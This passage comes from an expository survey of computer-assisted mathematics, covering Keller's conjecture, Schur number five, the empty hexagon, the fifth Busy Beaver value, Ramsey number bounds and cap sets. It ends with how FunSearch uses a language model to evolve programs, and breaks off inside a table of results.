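2. Along any line parallel to an axis, the cubes follow one another without gaps, so their positions on that axis differ by whole numbers and have the same fractional part. If we slide all the cubes with a given fractional part by the same amount, no gap opens. The exact fractions therefore don't matter, only which cubes share them. The 128 cubes form pairs with equal fractions along each axis, so there are at most 64 different fractions per axis.
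3. If s fractions are enough, we can take them to be 0, 1/s, 2/s and so on, and measure positions in steps of 1/s. The pattern repeats after two units, or 2s steps, so each coordinate becomes a digit from 0 to 2s − 1, and each cube becomes a string of seven digits.
4. Because the pattern repeats every two units, each axis behaves like a circle of length 2. Two intervals of length 1 on such a circle avoid overlapping only if they start exactly 1 apart. So two cubes avoid overlapping only if their strings differ by exactly s in some position. If they differ nowhere else, the cubes share a face.

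Two strings are therefore compatible if they differ by exactly s in some position and also differ in at least one other position. The *Keller graph* has a point for every string and joins the compatible pairs. A *clique* is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the conjecture fails in dimension seven exactly when the graph contains a clique of 128 points.

We can do the calculation by hand for the plane. A counterexample there needs 2² = 4 squares, and two fractions per axis are enough, so the strings have two digits from 0 to 3. Shifting all the squares together changes nothing, so we can assume that one string is 00. The strings compatible with it are 12, 21, 22, 23 and 32, but no two of these are compatible with each other. For example, the squares for 21 and 23 share an edge because the strings differ by 2 in the second digit but agree in the first, and the squares for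 21 and 12 overlap because the strings differ by only 1 in each digit. So no three strings are mutually compatible, and the conjecture holds in the plane.

In dimension seven, 64 fractions give about 563 trillion strings. Between 2015 and 2017 Kisielewicz and Łysakowska proved that six fractions are enough, then four, then three, which leaves 279,936 strings. These fall into 128 groups of 2,187. A clique of 128 would have to take one string from each group, which still allows more than 10⁴²⁷ choices.

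Brakensiek and colleagues then used symmetry. Reordering the axes or renaming digits in certain ways doesn't change which strings are compatible. By adapting an argument from 1940, they showed that if a clique of 128 exists, there is one that contains 0000000, 3100000 and a string that begins with 34 and ends with 111. Six of the digits in the next strings could take 3⁶ = 729 combinations, but symmetry reduced these to 25. Further steps of this kind produced 21,557 cases, which a SAT solver ruled out in 43 processor-hours. With general-purpose software for removing symmetry, this would have taken a few processor-years.

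"The Resolution of Keller's Conjecture" also reports searches for four fractions and for six, which took 77 and 82 hours. The extra searches make the result safer, because the proof that six fractions are enough is much simpler than the later proofs that fewer are enough. A formally verified program checked the solver's output, but the geometric reduction and the choice of the first three strings were proved only on paper.

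For the same graph in dimension eight, one example settles the question. In 2002 Mackey found a set of 256 mutually compatible strings, which a computer can check in under a second.

### Schur number five and the empty hexagon

The fifth *Schur number* is the largest n for which we can colour the numbers 1 to n with five colours so that no a, b and c with a + b = c all have the same colour. With two colours the answer is 4, as we saw with the five-number puzzle in the previous section. Schur's theorem guarantees that there is a limit, and a later refinement puts it at 321 or less for five colours. In 1994 Geoffrey Exoo found such a colouring of the numbers up to 160, but it was not known whether a longer one existed.

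Heule (2017), in *Schur Number Five*, proved that the numbers from 1 to 161 cannot be coloured with five colours without some a + b = c having all three numbers the same colour. The proof rules out all of the more than 10¹¹² possible colourings. Heule used cube-and-conquer, the method also used for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Because the five colours are interchangeable, a solver could repeat the same work for each of their 120 arrangements. To prevent this, he fixed the colours of 1 and 2 and added rules that determine the order of the others. Early experiments suggested that the job would still take many decades of processor time. A new way of choosing where to split the problem divided it into 10,330,615 parts and reduced the time to 14 years, or less than three days on a supercomputer.

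The proof for Schur's problem takes up two petabytes, about ten times as much as the triples proof in the same format. Checking it with a formally verified program took another 36 processor-years and covered everything except the dozen lines of code that state the problem. The result is even harder to explain than the triples result, where some numbers have the same colour in every good colouring, which gives a short reason why 7,825 fails. Schur's problem has 2,447,113,088 good colourings of the numbers up to 160, and no number has the same colour in all of them, apart from those whose colours Heule fixed to remove the symmetry.

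In the empty hexagon problem, too, mathematicians knew that a threshold existed before they found its value. Given a set of points in the plane with no three on a line, an *empty hexagon* is a convex hexagon whose corners are six of the points and which has no other point of the set inside. In 2006 Gerken and Nicolás independently proved that every large enough set contains one. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, showed that the exact threshold is 30 points.

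There are infinitely many sets of 30 points, but whether a set contains an empty hexagon depends only on whether each triple of points turns clockwise or anticlockwise when we visit its members in order. Thirty points have 4,060 triples, so there are at most 2⁴⁰⁶⁰ patterns to rule out. Heule and Scheucher credit their success to a compact encoding and a way of dividing the search that uses thousands of cores efficiently. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* followed in the same year, 2024.

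### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A *Turing machine* is a simple model of a computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. A table of rules determines its next step from the symbol it reads and which of a few internal states it is in. Some machines stop and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take before stopping, if it starts on a blank tape. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found such a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this was the record required showing that every other machine of this size either stops by then or never stops.

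There are about 16.7 trillion such machines. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how to avoid looking at most of them. The program starts with an empty table and fills in a rule only when the machine first needs it. For example, if the first rule moves the machine right and leaves it in the same state, the machine will move right forever and never use the other nine rules, which settles about 1.59 trillion machines at once. The program also keeps only one of any group of machines that differ only in the names of their states or in swapping left and right. This leaves 181,385,789 machines.

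The list of machines is finite, but proving that a machine never stops means proving something about infinitely many steps, and no general method can do this for every possible machine. The usual approach was to find a set of situations that includes the starting situation but no stopping situation, where the machine's next step from any situation in the set leads to another one in the set. Programs found such sets automatically for almost all the machines that don't simply repeat themselves. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long.

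Most of the people who did this work had no academic post. Tristan Stérin set up a website for the problem in 2022, and contributors shared programs that could decide whether more and more of the machines ever stop. In spring 2024 an anonymous contributor, mxdys, released a Coq proof that lists all the machines and settles each one. It now runs in about 45 minutes on 13 cores. By contrast, Allen Brady, who published the value of S(4) in 1983, had examined the last machines himself from printouts, and reported that their never stopping "was determined to the author's satisfaction".

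The 2025 paper also proves a second new value, 3,932,964, for machines with two states and four symbols. The team says it was lucky that no five-state machine was intractable. The behaviour of several six-state machines amounts to an unsolved problem in mathematics, and someone has built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

### Testing the shared features

The table compares these proofs with the triples proof. It uses the later, better-documented version of a result where there is one.

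| Result | Finite reduction | Symmetry used | Cases left | Computing time | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem (1990s version) | Method by Kempe, Birkhoff and Heesch, with no guarantee of success | Renaming colours | 633 groups, with up to 20 million cases each | Minutes for the unavoidability half | Whole theorem in Coq, 2005 |
| Stronger four colour theorem (2026) | Inoue and colleagues, extending the same method | Similar neighbourhoods handled together | Over 8,200 groups and 2¹⁰⁰ neighbourhoods | About two hours on 256 cores | Public code, no formal proof |
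| Plane of order 10 (2020 version) | Finite from the start; MacWilliams, Sloane, Thompson and Carter narrowed it | Reordering rows and columns | 639,075 partial tables | 24 processor-months | Checked certificates, but theory not formalised |
| Boolean Pythagorean triples (2016) | None beforehand | Swapping two colours | 1 million cubes | 35,000 processor-hours | Coq |
| Schur number five (2017) | Schur, 1917 | Renaming five colours | 10,330,615 | 14 processor-years | Verified checker, except for the encoding |
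| Keller's conjecture (2019) | Hajós, Szabó, Corrádi, Kisielewicz and Łysakowska | Reordering axes and renaming digits | 21,557 | 43 processor-hours | Verified checker, but reduction on paper |
| Empty hexagon (2024) | Gerken and Nicolás, 2006 | Only the turn of each triple matters | Up to 2⁴⁰⁶⁰ patterns before solving | Thousands of cores in parallel | Formal verification, 2024 |
| Fifth Busy Beaver value (2024) | Finite list, but an infinite question for each machine | Renaming states, swapping left and right | 181,385,789 machines | 45 minutes on 13 cores | Coq throughout |

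The number of cases is a poor guide to the amount of computing a proof needs. The Busy Beaver proof covers 181 million machines in about ten core-hours, while the proof for Schur number five has 10 million cases and took 14 CPU-years. The Busy Beaver proof ran quickly because people had spent years writing programs that dismiss whole families of machines. The Schur proof needed less thought about the problem itself.

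A theorem guaranteed in advance that the search could end for Schur number five, the empty hexagon and Keller's conjecture, and the projective plane was already a finite question. The searches for the four colour theorem, the Pythagorean triples problem and the fifth Busy Beaver value had no such guarantee. They could have gone on forever or got stuck on a few cases, and Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the Busy Beaver value. A finite reduction therefore makes success more likely, but it isn't necessary, and it isn't always enough. Keller's conjecture had one by 1990, with 64 fractions per axis, but was settled only once that number was much smaller. The cut from 64 to six seems to have mattered most, since going from six to three only halved the computing time.

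Symmetry helps less than the table suggests. Until someone finds a way to remove it, symmetry makes a problem harder for a solver, which checks equivalent cases repeatedly. The triples problem has almost no symmetry, and a SAT solver still solved it. In the Busy Beaver problem, renaming states and swapping left and right can shorten the list of machines at most 48-fold, but the whole reduction is about 92,000-fold. Most of it comes from counting machines as the same if they differ only in rules they never use.

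Nearly all the problems have simple, local constraints. Each constraint involves three numbers in Schur's problem, two strings in Keller's, and two rows and two columns in the projective plane. A solver can therefore reject a candidate after filling in a small part of it. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) says more generally that SAT solvers suit conjectures with simple constraints and an enormous search, while computer algebra suits long calculations with little search. The Busy Beaver problem is the clear exception. Each step of a machine is simple, but whether it ever stops can depend on its whole history, and this is where the contributors needed the most new ideas.

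All of these results can have certificates, but the early ones did not, and the mismatches over the projective plane show why that matters. Certificates take a lot of computing. For Schur number five, producing and checking the certificate in a verifiable form took more than twice as long as finding the proof. Certificates also cover only what the computer did, so in Keller's problem and the projective plane, checking the computation would not reveal an error in the theory done on paper.

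In several cases people also had a good guess at the answer long before the proof. Exoo's colouring was 23 years old when Heule proved that it was the best possible, and the record Busy Beaver machine was 35 years old when its record was proved to be the maximum. Scott Aaronson had conjectured this in 2020, because nobody had broken the record in 30 years. But that kind of evidence can mislead. A variant of Schur's problem ignores sums such as 1 + 1 = 2, as the nine-number puzzle did. A conjecture from the 1950s put the limit for five colours at 196, and as late as 2012 no published colouring had gone further. *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives a colouring of the numbers up to 207.

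## Ramsey numbers: small values by search, growth rates by argument

Ramsey numbers let us compare search and argument on a single subject, because mathematicians use computer search to find small Ramsey numbers and arguments on paper to find how fast the numbers grow.

Ramsey numbers are usually introduced with a party where any two guests either know each other or are strangers. How many guests are needed to guarantee that three of them all know one another or three are all strangers? Five are not enough. If five guests sit at a round table and each knows only their two neighbors, any three include both a pair who know each other and a pair who don't.

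Any group of six guests includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. One guest, Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows Bob, Carol and Dan. If any two of them know each other, those two and Ann all know each other. If not, Bob, Carol and Dan are all strangers. If Ann is instead a stranger to three guests, the same argument works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

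The *Ramsey number* R(s,t) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees s mutual acquaintances or t mutual strangers. For example, R(3,3) = 6. A party can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each guest and a line between any two who know each other. An (s,t)-graph is one with neither s mutual acquaintances nor t mutual strangers. Frank Ramsey proved in 1930 that all these numbers are finite, but very few of them are known. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) lists exact values of R(3,t) for t from 3 to 9, along with R(4,4) = 18 and R(4,5) = 25.

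### Gluing graphs together

We can prove by hand that R(3,4) is at most 9. Suppose that nine guests at a party include no three mutual acquaintances and no four mutual strangers. The guests Ann knows must all be strangers to one another, so there are at most three of them. The guests she doesn't know can't include three mutual strangers, who would make four with Ann, or three mutual acquaintances. Since R(3,3) = 6, there are at most five of them. Ann has eight fellow guests, so she knows exactly three, and so does everyone else. Adding up everyone's acquaintances gives 9 × 3 = 27. But that total counts each pair of acquaintances twice, so it must be even, and no such party can exist.

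For R(4,5), the same reasoning only gives an upper bound of 31. Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski lowered it to 25 in 1995 by using computers to glue smaller graphs together. Suppose a (4,5)-graph on 25 people exists. The people each person knows form a (3,5)-graph, which has at most 13 people, and the people they don't know form a (4,4)-graph, which has at most 17. So everyone knows between 7 and 13 people. These 25 numbers can't all be odd, because their total counts each acquaintance twice and must be even, so somebody knows 8, 10 or 12 people.

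Suppose Ann knows 10 people. Up to relabelling, there are 313 (3,5)-graphs on 10 points and 130,816 (4,4)-graphs on 14 points, which makes about 41 million pairs. Each pair leaves undecided the 140 relationships between the 10 people Ann knows and the 14 she doesn't, and a program has to show that every way of filling them in creates a forbidden group.

Programs keep this manageable by handling many choices at once. The talk slides *graph generation and ramsey numbers* (2017) explain Radziszowski's idea for adding one person to a graph. The program starts with every possible set of acquaintances for the new person. Whenever some of these sets would create a forbidden group, it splits the collection into smaller ranges that exclude them, without listing the sets one by one.

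In 2024 Thibault Gauthier and Chad Brown formally proved that R(4,5) = 25, using the proof assistant HOL4 and a SAT solver. They merged similar gluing problems so that the solver had fewer to refute.

### Why R(5,5) is stuck between 43 and 46

In 1989, Geoffrey Exoo proved that R(5,5) is at least 43 by finding a single (5,5)-graph on 42 points, but nobody has found one on 43 points.

The upper bound on R(5,5) depends on R(4,5), which is 25. Each point in a (5,5)-graph has at most 24 neighbours and at most 24 non-neighbours, so the graph has at most 49 points and R(5,5) is at most 50. McKay and Radziszowski lowered this bound to 49, and Angeltveit and McKay (2017) lowered it to 48 in *R(5,5) ≤ 48*. In a (5,5)-graph with 48 points, every point would have either 24 neighbours or 24 non-neighbours, and those 24 points would form one of the largest possible (4,5)-graphs or the complement of one.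 Angeltveit and McKay completed the catalogue of these 24-point (4,5)-graphs.

*R(5,5) ≤ 46* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) proves its bound by combining linear programming with many computer-checked cases. Proving R(5,5) ≤ 45 is harder because the constraints are looser. In a party of 45, a guest may know 20 to 24 others, and there are far more (4,5)-graphs of the smaller sizes to consider. *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (October 2026) still gave the range for R(5,5) as 43 to 46.

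Many mathematicians suspect that R(5,5) is 43. Angeltveit and McKay's reason in 2017 was that extensive computer searches had failed to find a (5,5)-graph on 43 points. McKay and Radziszowski had already reported 656 (5,5)-graphs on 42 points. In unpublished work, McKay and Lieby showed that any other (5,5)-graph on 42 points would have no 37-point piece in common with any of the 656, so it would have to look very different from the known ones. This is better evidence than a long-standing record alone, which misled people about the weak Schur numbers. But a proof of 43 would still have to rule out every graph on 43 points, and there are 2⁹⁰³ ways to choose which of the 903 pairs of points are joined.

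Upper bounds for other Ramsey numbers also need both argument and computing. When each pair of guests can have one of four relationships instead of two, the smallest party that guarantees three guests who all have the same relationship with each other was known to have between 51 and 62 guests. Tatarevic (2026), in *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)*, lowered the upper bound to 60 with a counting argument, a classification of small neighbourhoods and SAT solvers.

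### New records from single graphs

Search has been most productive for lower bounds, because a single graph is enough to prove one. Nagda and colleagues raised nine lower bounds by 1 to 6 each with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite search programs and keeps those that score best. Each program worked for its own Ramsey number and did not seem to work for others, even when run for a fairly long time. Most of the programs started from graphs with a regular algebraic or circular structure, and only a few started from random graphs.

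*Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) improved two more lower bounds. The search for R(8,10) began with a published graph on 342 points. Adding a copy of one point created 10,146 conflicts, meaning groups of eight mutual acquaintances or ten mutual strangers. The program then repeatedly picked a conflict, switched one pair in it between acquaintances and strangers, and mostly kept changes that reduced the number of conflicts. Four runs totalling about half an hour brought the count down to 102, 30, 6 and finally 0. Adding a second point took longer. The search stalled with a few conflicts left, until the program scrambled a small region of the graph and removed the conflicts this created.

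An AI coding agent wrote and ran Cremer's programs under his guidance. Separately, GPT-6 Pro found three graphs on 343 points, each in its own session, after a one-sentence request to improve the bound.

*Ramsey number R(4,20) ≥ 252* (Yu, 2026) made a much larger improvement by restricting the search to a smaller set of graphs. The 251 points form 31,375 pairs, so there are 2³¹³⁷⁵ possible graphs. Yu placed the points in a circle and let the distance between two points decide whether they are joined, which left 125 yes-or-no choices. The 125 distances can be sorted by number theory into five classes of 25, and Yu searched only within pairs of classes, which left 50 choices for each pair. The idea came from a similar graph on 313 points that already gave a strong bound for R(4,22).

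| Ramsey number | Lower bound before 2026 | Nagda and colleagues | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) | 60 | 61 | |
| R(3,18) | 99 | 100 | |
| R(4,13) | 138 | 139 | |
| R(4,14) | 147 | 148 | |
| R(4,15) | 158 | 159 | |
| R(4,16) | 170 | 174 | |
| R(4,18) | 205 | 209 | |
| R(4,19) | 213 | 219 | |
| R(4,20) | 234 | 237 | 252 (Yu) |
| R(4,21) | 242 | | 252 (Yu) |
| R(6,8) | 134 | | 135 (Cremer) |
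| R(8,10) | 343 | | 345 (Cremer) |

These gains are small compared with the remaining gaps between the lower and upper bounds. The upper bound is 423 for R(6,8) and 4,402 for R(8,10). The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) called Cremer's work a reasonable use of AI because theory "really doesn't help us at all" with such bounds. Yu's result suggests that this is too strong. Theory can guide the search for a graph even though it doesn't supply one, and here it helped improve the bound by 15, compared with AlphaEvolve's 3.

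### How fast R(k,k) grows

The other line of work asks how R(k,k) behaves as k goes to infinity. In 1935 Paul Erdős and George Szekeres proved that it is less than 4ᵏ. Paulson (2025), in *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle*, presents the idea as a simple algorithm:

1. Start with 4ᵏ people and pick one of them.
2. Keep either the people they know or the people they don't, whichever group is larger. Label the chosen person "knows" or "doesn't know" to match.
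3. Pick someone from the remaining group and repeat.

Each round keeps at least half of the others in the group, so we can pick 2k − 1 people before the group runs out. At least k of them have the same label. Someone labelled "knows" knows everybody picked later, so k such people all know one another. Likewise, k people labelled "doesn't know" are all strangers to one another.

Erdős proved a lower bound in 1947 with an argument about random coin tosses. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair among 11 people to decide whether they know each other. There are 462 groups of five, and each has a 1 in 512 chance of being all acquaintances or all strangers. The expected number of such groups is 462/512, which is less than 1, so at least one outcome has none. This proves that R(5,5) is at least 12 without constructing an example. For general k, the same calculation gives a lower bound of about 2^(k/2)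 for R(k,k).

The base of the exponential was known to lie between √2 ≈ 1.41 and 4, and for almost 90 years nobody lowered the upper limit. Campos, Griffiths and colleagues did so in *An exponential improvement for diagonal Ramsey* (2023). Wigderson's *Exposé Bourbaki 1230* (2026) gives their bound as 3.993ᵏ.

Their method is to look for a *book*, which consists of t people who all know one another and a much larger group Y whose members all know those t people. The proof is complete if Y contains k − t mutual acquaintances or k mutual strangers. The classical bound for this lopsided Ramsey problem is exponentially smaller than the one for the original problem.

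The difficulty is building the book without using up Y. The algorithm picks people from a second group, X, and tracks the share of pairs between X and Y who know each other. If adding a person to the book would lower this share, the people in X whom that person doesn't know must be unusually well connected to the people in Y whom the person does know. The algorithm moves to those two groups instead, and the share rises. The share can't exceed 1, so this can happen only a limited number of times, and enough of Y remains.

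Gupta, Ndiaye, Norin and Wei later lowered the base to about 3.80 in *Optimizing the CGMS upper bound on Ramsey numbers* (2024), and Lu and Wang lowered it to 3.69507 in *Retained-Set Descent for Diagonal Ramsey Numbers* (2026). Lu and Wang also proved that their method can't get below about 3.68 from the same starting point.

According to *An improved algebraic construction for Ramsey numbers* (2026), the exponential rate of the lower bound has stayed the same for almost eighty years. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (Ma, Shen and Xie, 2025) improved the rate when one of the two clique sizes is a fixed multiple of the other, but not when they are equal.

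### The growth of R(4,t)

We can also fix one number and let the other grow. For R(4,t), the upper bound has long been about t³/(log t)², but lower bounds from random graphs reached only about t^2.5. Bradač explains in *Off-diagonal Ramsey numbers* (2026) that purely random constructions are unlikely to do better. Sam Mattheus and Jacques Verstraëte closed most of the gap with a lower bound of about t³/(log t)⁴, published in 2024.

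Mattheus and Verstraëte began with a Hermitian unital, a special set of points in a finite geometry. The vertices of their graph are the lines that cross this set, and two lines are joined if they meet at a point of the set. All the lines through one such point are joined to one another, so they form a huge clique. But the geometry guarantees that among any four lines that are all joined to one another, three pass through the same point. They randomly split the lines through each point into two groups and kept only the connections between groups. This leaves no three lines through the same point all joined to one another, so the graph no longer contains four lines that are all joined.

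They still had to avoid large groups of mutual strangers. They proved that the graph has relatively few such groups, then kept a random selection of the lines, small enough that probably none of the groups survived whole.

### What the small values leave out

Nobody could have inferred these growth rates from the known values. R(3,3) is 6, R(4,4) is 18 and R(5,5) is between 43 and 46, and three numbers are consistent with exponential growth at almost any base. The bound of Campos and colleagues holds only for large enough k. Even if it held at k = 5, it would lower the upper bound on R(5,5) only from 1,024 to about 1,015, far above the true value, which is at most 46.

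Exact values of R(4,t) are known only up to t = 5. The older lower bound grows like t^2.5/(log t)², and Mattheus and Verstraëte's grows like t³/(log t)⁴. If the constants in front are equal, the newer formula gives the smaller number until t reaches about 5,500. At that value of t the graphs have about 30 million points, while the record graphs found by search have a few hundred.

The constructions don't help much with small Ramsey numbers either. In *Small Ramsey numbers in Lean*, Kejriwal (2026) made several quick attempts to beat published lower bounds using graphs based on Hermitian unitals, and none succeeded.

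Search and argument answer different questions here, so comparing them can't show that argument is the better method. Finding R(5,5) is a finite problem that a large enough search could in principle settle. A growth rate concerns infinitely many numbers, and no one knows how to reduce it to a finite check. Answering one question would not answer the other, so a proof that R(5,5) = 43 would not change the base 3.695.

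But search and argument help each other. Gluing relies on the same observation about Ann's acquaintances as the hand proof for R(3,4). Search may also help lower the upper bound, because Gupta and colleagues reduced it to choosing functions that satisfy certain inequalities. Their argument lets a program score such choices, so *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) includes lowering the base as a benchmark problem.

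### Language models and the growth rates

Since 2026, language models have improved known results on the growth rates of Ramsey numbers. Before then, computers could be credited with finding the graphs and mathematicians with finding the growth rates. In April 2026 an internal OpenAI model answered a question that Erdős had asked in 1971. According to *Ramsey ratio in Lean*, the model's three-page proof shows that for fixed k the ratio R(k,t+1)/R(k,t) approaches 1 as t grows.

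The larger advance came in May and June. For s ≥ 5, the best lower bound on R(s,t) had grown with an exponent of (s + 1)/2 in t since 1977, while the upper bound had an exponent of s − 1. Bradač raised the lower exponent to s − 2 with graphs built from perpendicular directions in a finite space. An internal OpenAI model then raised it to s − 1, which settles the growth for every fixed s apart from powers of log t.

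In Scientific American's *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, Marcelo Campos calls the model's step an important tweak that was "very much based on the idea that was already there". That fairly describes where the method came from, but for s = 5, Bradač's own exponent was 3, the same as the one from 1977, so the whole improvement to 4 came from the model.

In September OpenAI released a sharper lower bound for R(5,t), with the correct power of log t up to an arbitrarily small error. *The logarithmic exponent of the Ramsey number r(4,t)* (Lin and Zhang, 2026), a short note, carries it over to R(4,t). If a party has no five mutual acquaintances, the people any one guest knows include no four mutual acquaintances. A classical theorem shows that if the party is also large and has no big group of mutual strangers, some guest must know very many people, and the graph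 of acquaintances among those people gives a good lower bound for R(4,t). That bound is now t³/(log t)², apart from a factor that grows more slowly than any power of log t.

In some problems, each small instance is a search problem but the general statement needs a pattern. The figure Bₙ consists of two people who know each other and n others who know both of them. An upper bound of 4n − 1 for the Ramsey number of Bₙ₋₁ against Bₙ is nearly fifty years old, and for any particular n a single graph on 4n − 2 points would show that it is exact. Wesley (2026), in *Constructions for Nearly Diagonal Book Ramsey Numbers*, proved that it is exact for several new infinite families of n, some of them with help from a multi-agent AI system. Finding a general construction is one of the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection. For problems of this type, Epoch AI asks for an algorithm that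 produces the object for any n, and tests the algorithm on values of n too large for search.

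## Cap sets and FunSearch

One good finite example of a cap set gives a lower bound on the growth of cap sets in every dimension, whereas a record graph for one Ramsey number has almost no bearing on how fast Ramsey numbers grow. The value of a single example made cap sets a natural target for FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023 in which a language model rewrites short programs. The upper bound on their growth came seven years earlier from a short argument about polynomials.

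### The card game Set

The points of n-dimensional space over three elements are the lists of n digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a *line* if, in every position, their digits are all the same or all different, which happens exactly when the digits in each position add up to a multiple of 3. A *cap set* is a set of points that contains no line.

The card game Set uses the same rule in four dimensions. Players look for combinations based on the shape, colour, shading and number of the symbols, as Scientific American explains. Each feature has three versions, so the 81 cards correspond to the 81 points with four digits, and a winning combination of three cards is a line. The largest cap set in four dimensions has 20 points, so 20 cards may contain no winning combination, but any 21 must contain one.

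In two dimensions, the nine points form a 3 by 3 grid with 12 lines: three rows, three columns and six diagonals, some of which wrap around the edge, such as 01, 12, 20. The four points 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set because the points of a line must include all three digits, 0, 1 and 2, in at least one position, and none of these four uses the digit 2.

Five points are too many. A row can hold at most two points of a cap set, so five points would have to split into rows of two, two and one. Let P be the point that is alone in its row. Four lines pass through P, and every other point lies on exactly one of them. One of these lines is P's row, so the other four points of the cap set lie on the remaining three lines. Two of those four points must share a line, and since P is also on it, all three of the line's points are in the cap set, which is not allowed.

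Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to six dimensions, where the values are 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112. The eight-dimensional space has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known in it before 2023 had 496.

### From one cap set to every dimension

Attaching every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension. If three points of the new set add up to zero, they do so in each half, which means their halves are equal and the three points are identical. Combining k copies of the four-point set therefore gives 4ᵏ points in 2k dimensions, or 2ⁿ points in n dimensions. Combining copies of the 112-point set in six dimensions gives about 2.195ⁿ. The *growth constant* is the limit, as n grows, of the nth root of the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, and any cap set gives a lower bound for it.

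In 2004 Yves Edel reached 2.217389 by combining cap sets in a cleverer way. He used three small cap sets, labelled 0, 1 and 2, and a list of words made of those labels. Each word gives a product of small cap sets. If the words differ from one another in the right way, the list is called an *admissible set*, and the union of the products is a cap set.

*Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, 2026) uses an especially simple version. Label 0 stands for the single point whose digits are all 0. Labels 1 and 2 stand for two cap sets that don't contain this point, chosen so that a point of one plus a point of the other never gives zero. With three positions, the words are 022, 102 and 110. If we take one point from each word, the second position holds a point of set 2, the zero point and a point of set 1, which can't add up to zero. If we take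 two points from one word and one from another, the position where the first word has its 0 holds two zero points and one nonzero point, which can't add up to zero.

With 17 positions, this construction improves on the four-point cap set, giving 17 × 4³² points in 68 dimensions where plain repetition gives 16 × 4³². Hametner and Tyrrell proved that some improvement of this kind is possible for every cap set, so repeating a single cap set can never reach the growth constant. However, the improvement would change the record they started from, 2.2203, only in the 452nd decimal place.

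### How FunSearch works

FunSearch looks for short programs that build cap sets instead of looking for the cap sets themselves. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for cap sets:

1. People write a verifier that checks whether a set contains a line and returns the set's size as its score. For 512 points, it can take each of the 130,816 pairs, work out the one point that would complete the line, and check that this point is missing.
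2. People also write a fixed program, the *skeleton*. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The only part that can change is the priority function, which gives each point a number.
3. A database stores priority functions in separate populations called *islands*. Each island starts with a trivial function that gives every point the same priority.
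4. FunSearch picks an island and takes two of its functions, favouring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt as versions 0 and 1, with the better one second, followed by the heading of an empty version 2. A language model then writes version 2. This is *best-shot prompting*.
5. The system runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards functions that crash, take too long or give an invalid set, and returns the others to the same island with their scores.
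6. Every four hours, the system wipes the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest. It restarts each of them with a top function from a surviving island.

If ties go to the point first in numerical order, the trivial function selects the points without the digit 2. In eight dimensions that gives 256 points, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The islands reduce the risk that the whole search gets stuck on one mediocre idea. The language model, Codey, had no special training on the problem, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues think it used little of the mathematical context. They describe it as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

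Searching for programs is biased toward regular objects, because a short program can only describe a set that has some pattern. FunSearch's largest admissible set has more than 200,000 words, but a program of only a few lines generates it. A search that changes one word at a time isn't biased toward regular sets.

Repeatedly rewriting programs and keeping the best scorers is now called *code evolution*. Before FunSearch, researchers had paired language models with automatic scoring, for example to design simulated robots. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch as the first use of a language model to make discoveries on open problems in the mathematical sciences, and in 2024 the company applied the method to competitive programming. FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of code. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues,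 2025) lists open-source systems of this kind, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

### The two records

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. The program it found treats a point differently depending on whether digits at equal distances from its two ends match. The researchers simplified the code by hand into an explicit construction, which shares some features with the 112-point cap set in six dimensions.

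Only four of the 140 runs found 512 points. Romera-Paredes and colleagues report using about a million samples from the language model. That is probably the figure for each run, since one successful search for an admissible set took about two million. If so, the 140 runs together may have generated more than a hundred million programs.

The 512-point set did not improve the growth constant, because repeating it gives only about 2.181ⁿ, less than the 112-point set gives. The second record came from admissible sets, which FunSearch built with the same kind of skeleton. Tyrrell (2023), in *New lower bounds for cap sets*, had obtained the previous bound of 2.2180 by using a SAT solver to find admissible sets.

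FunSearch first found an admissible set of 792 words with 12 letters each, in three of five runs. This raised the bound to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. They confirmed that rotating the letters within any group turned each word in the set into a word also in the set. There are 81 ways to combine these rotations, so one word can generate up to 80 others.

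The researchers then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller and longer words feasible. Two of five runs found a complete set of 3,003 words with 15 letters, giving a bound of 2.219486. An incomplete set of 237,984 words with 24 letters raised it to 2.2202. All 15 runs on admissible sets beat Tyrrell's bound, so this record was much easier to reach than the one in eight dimensions.

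### Which parts of the system mattered

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports the results of removing one part of FunSearch at a time. Each version had five attempts to find the complete set of 15-letter words.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
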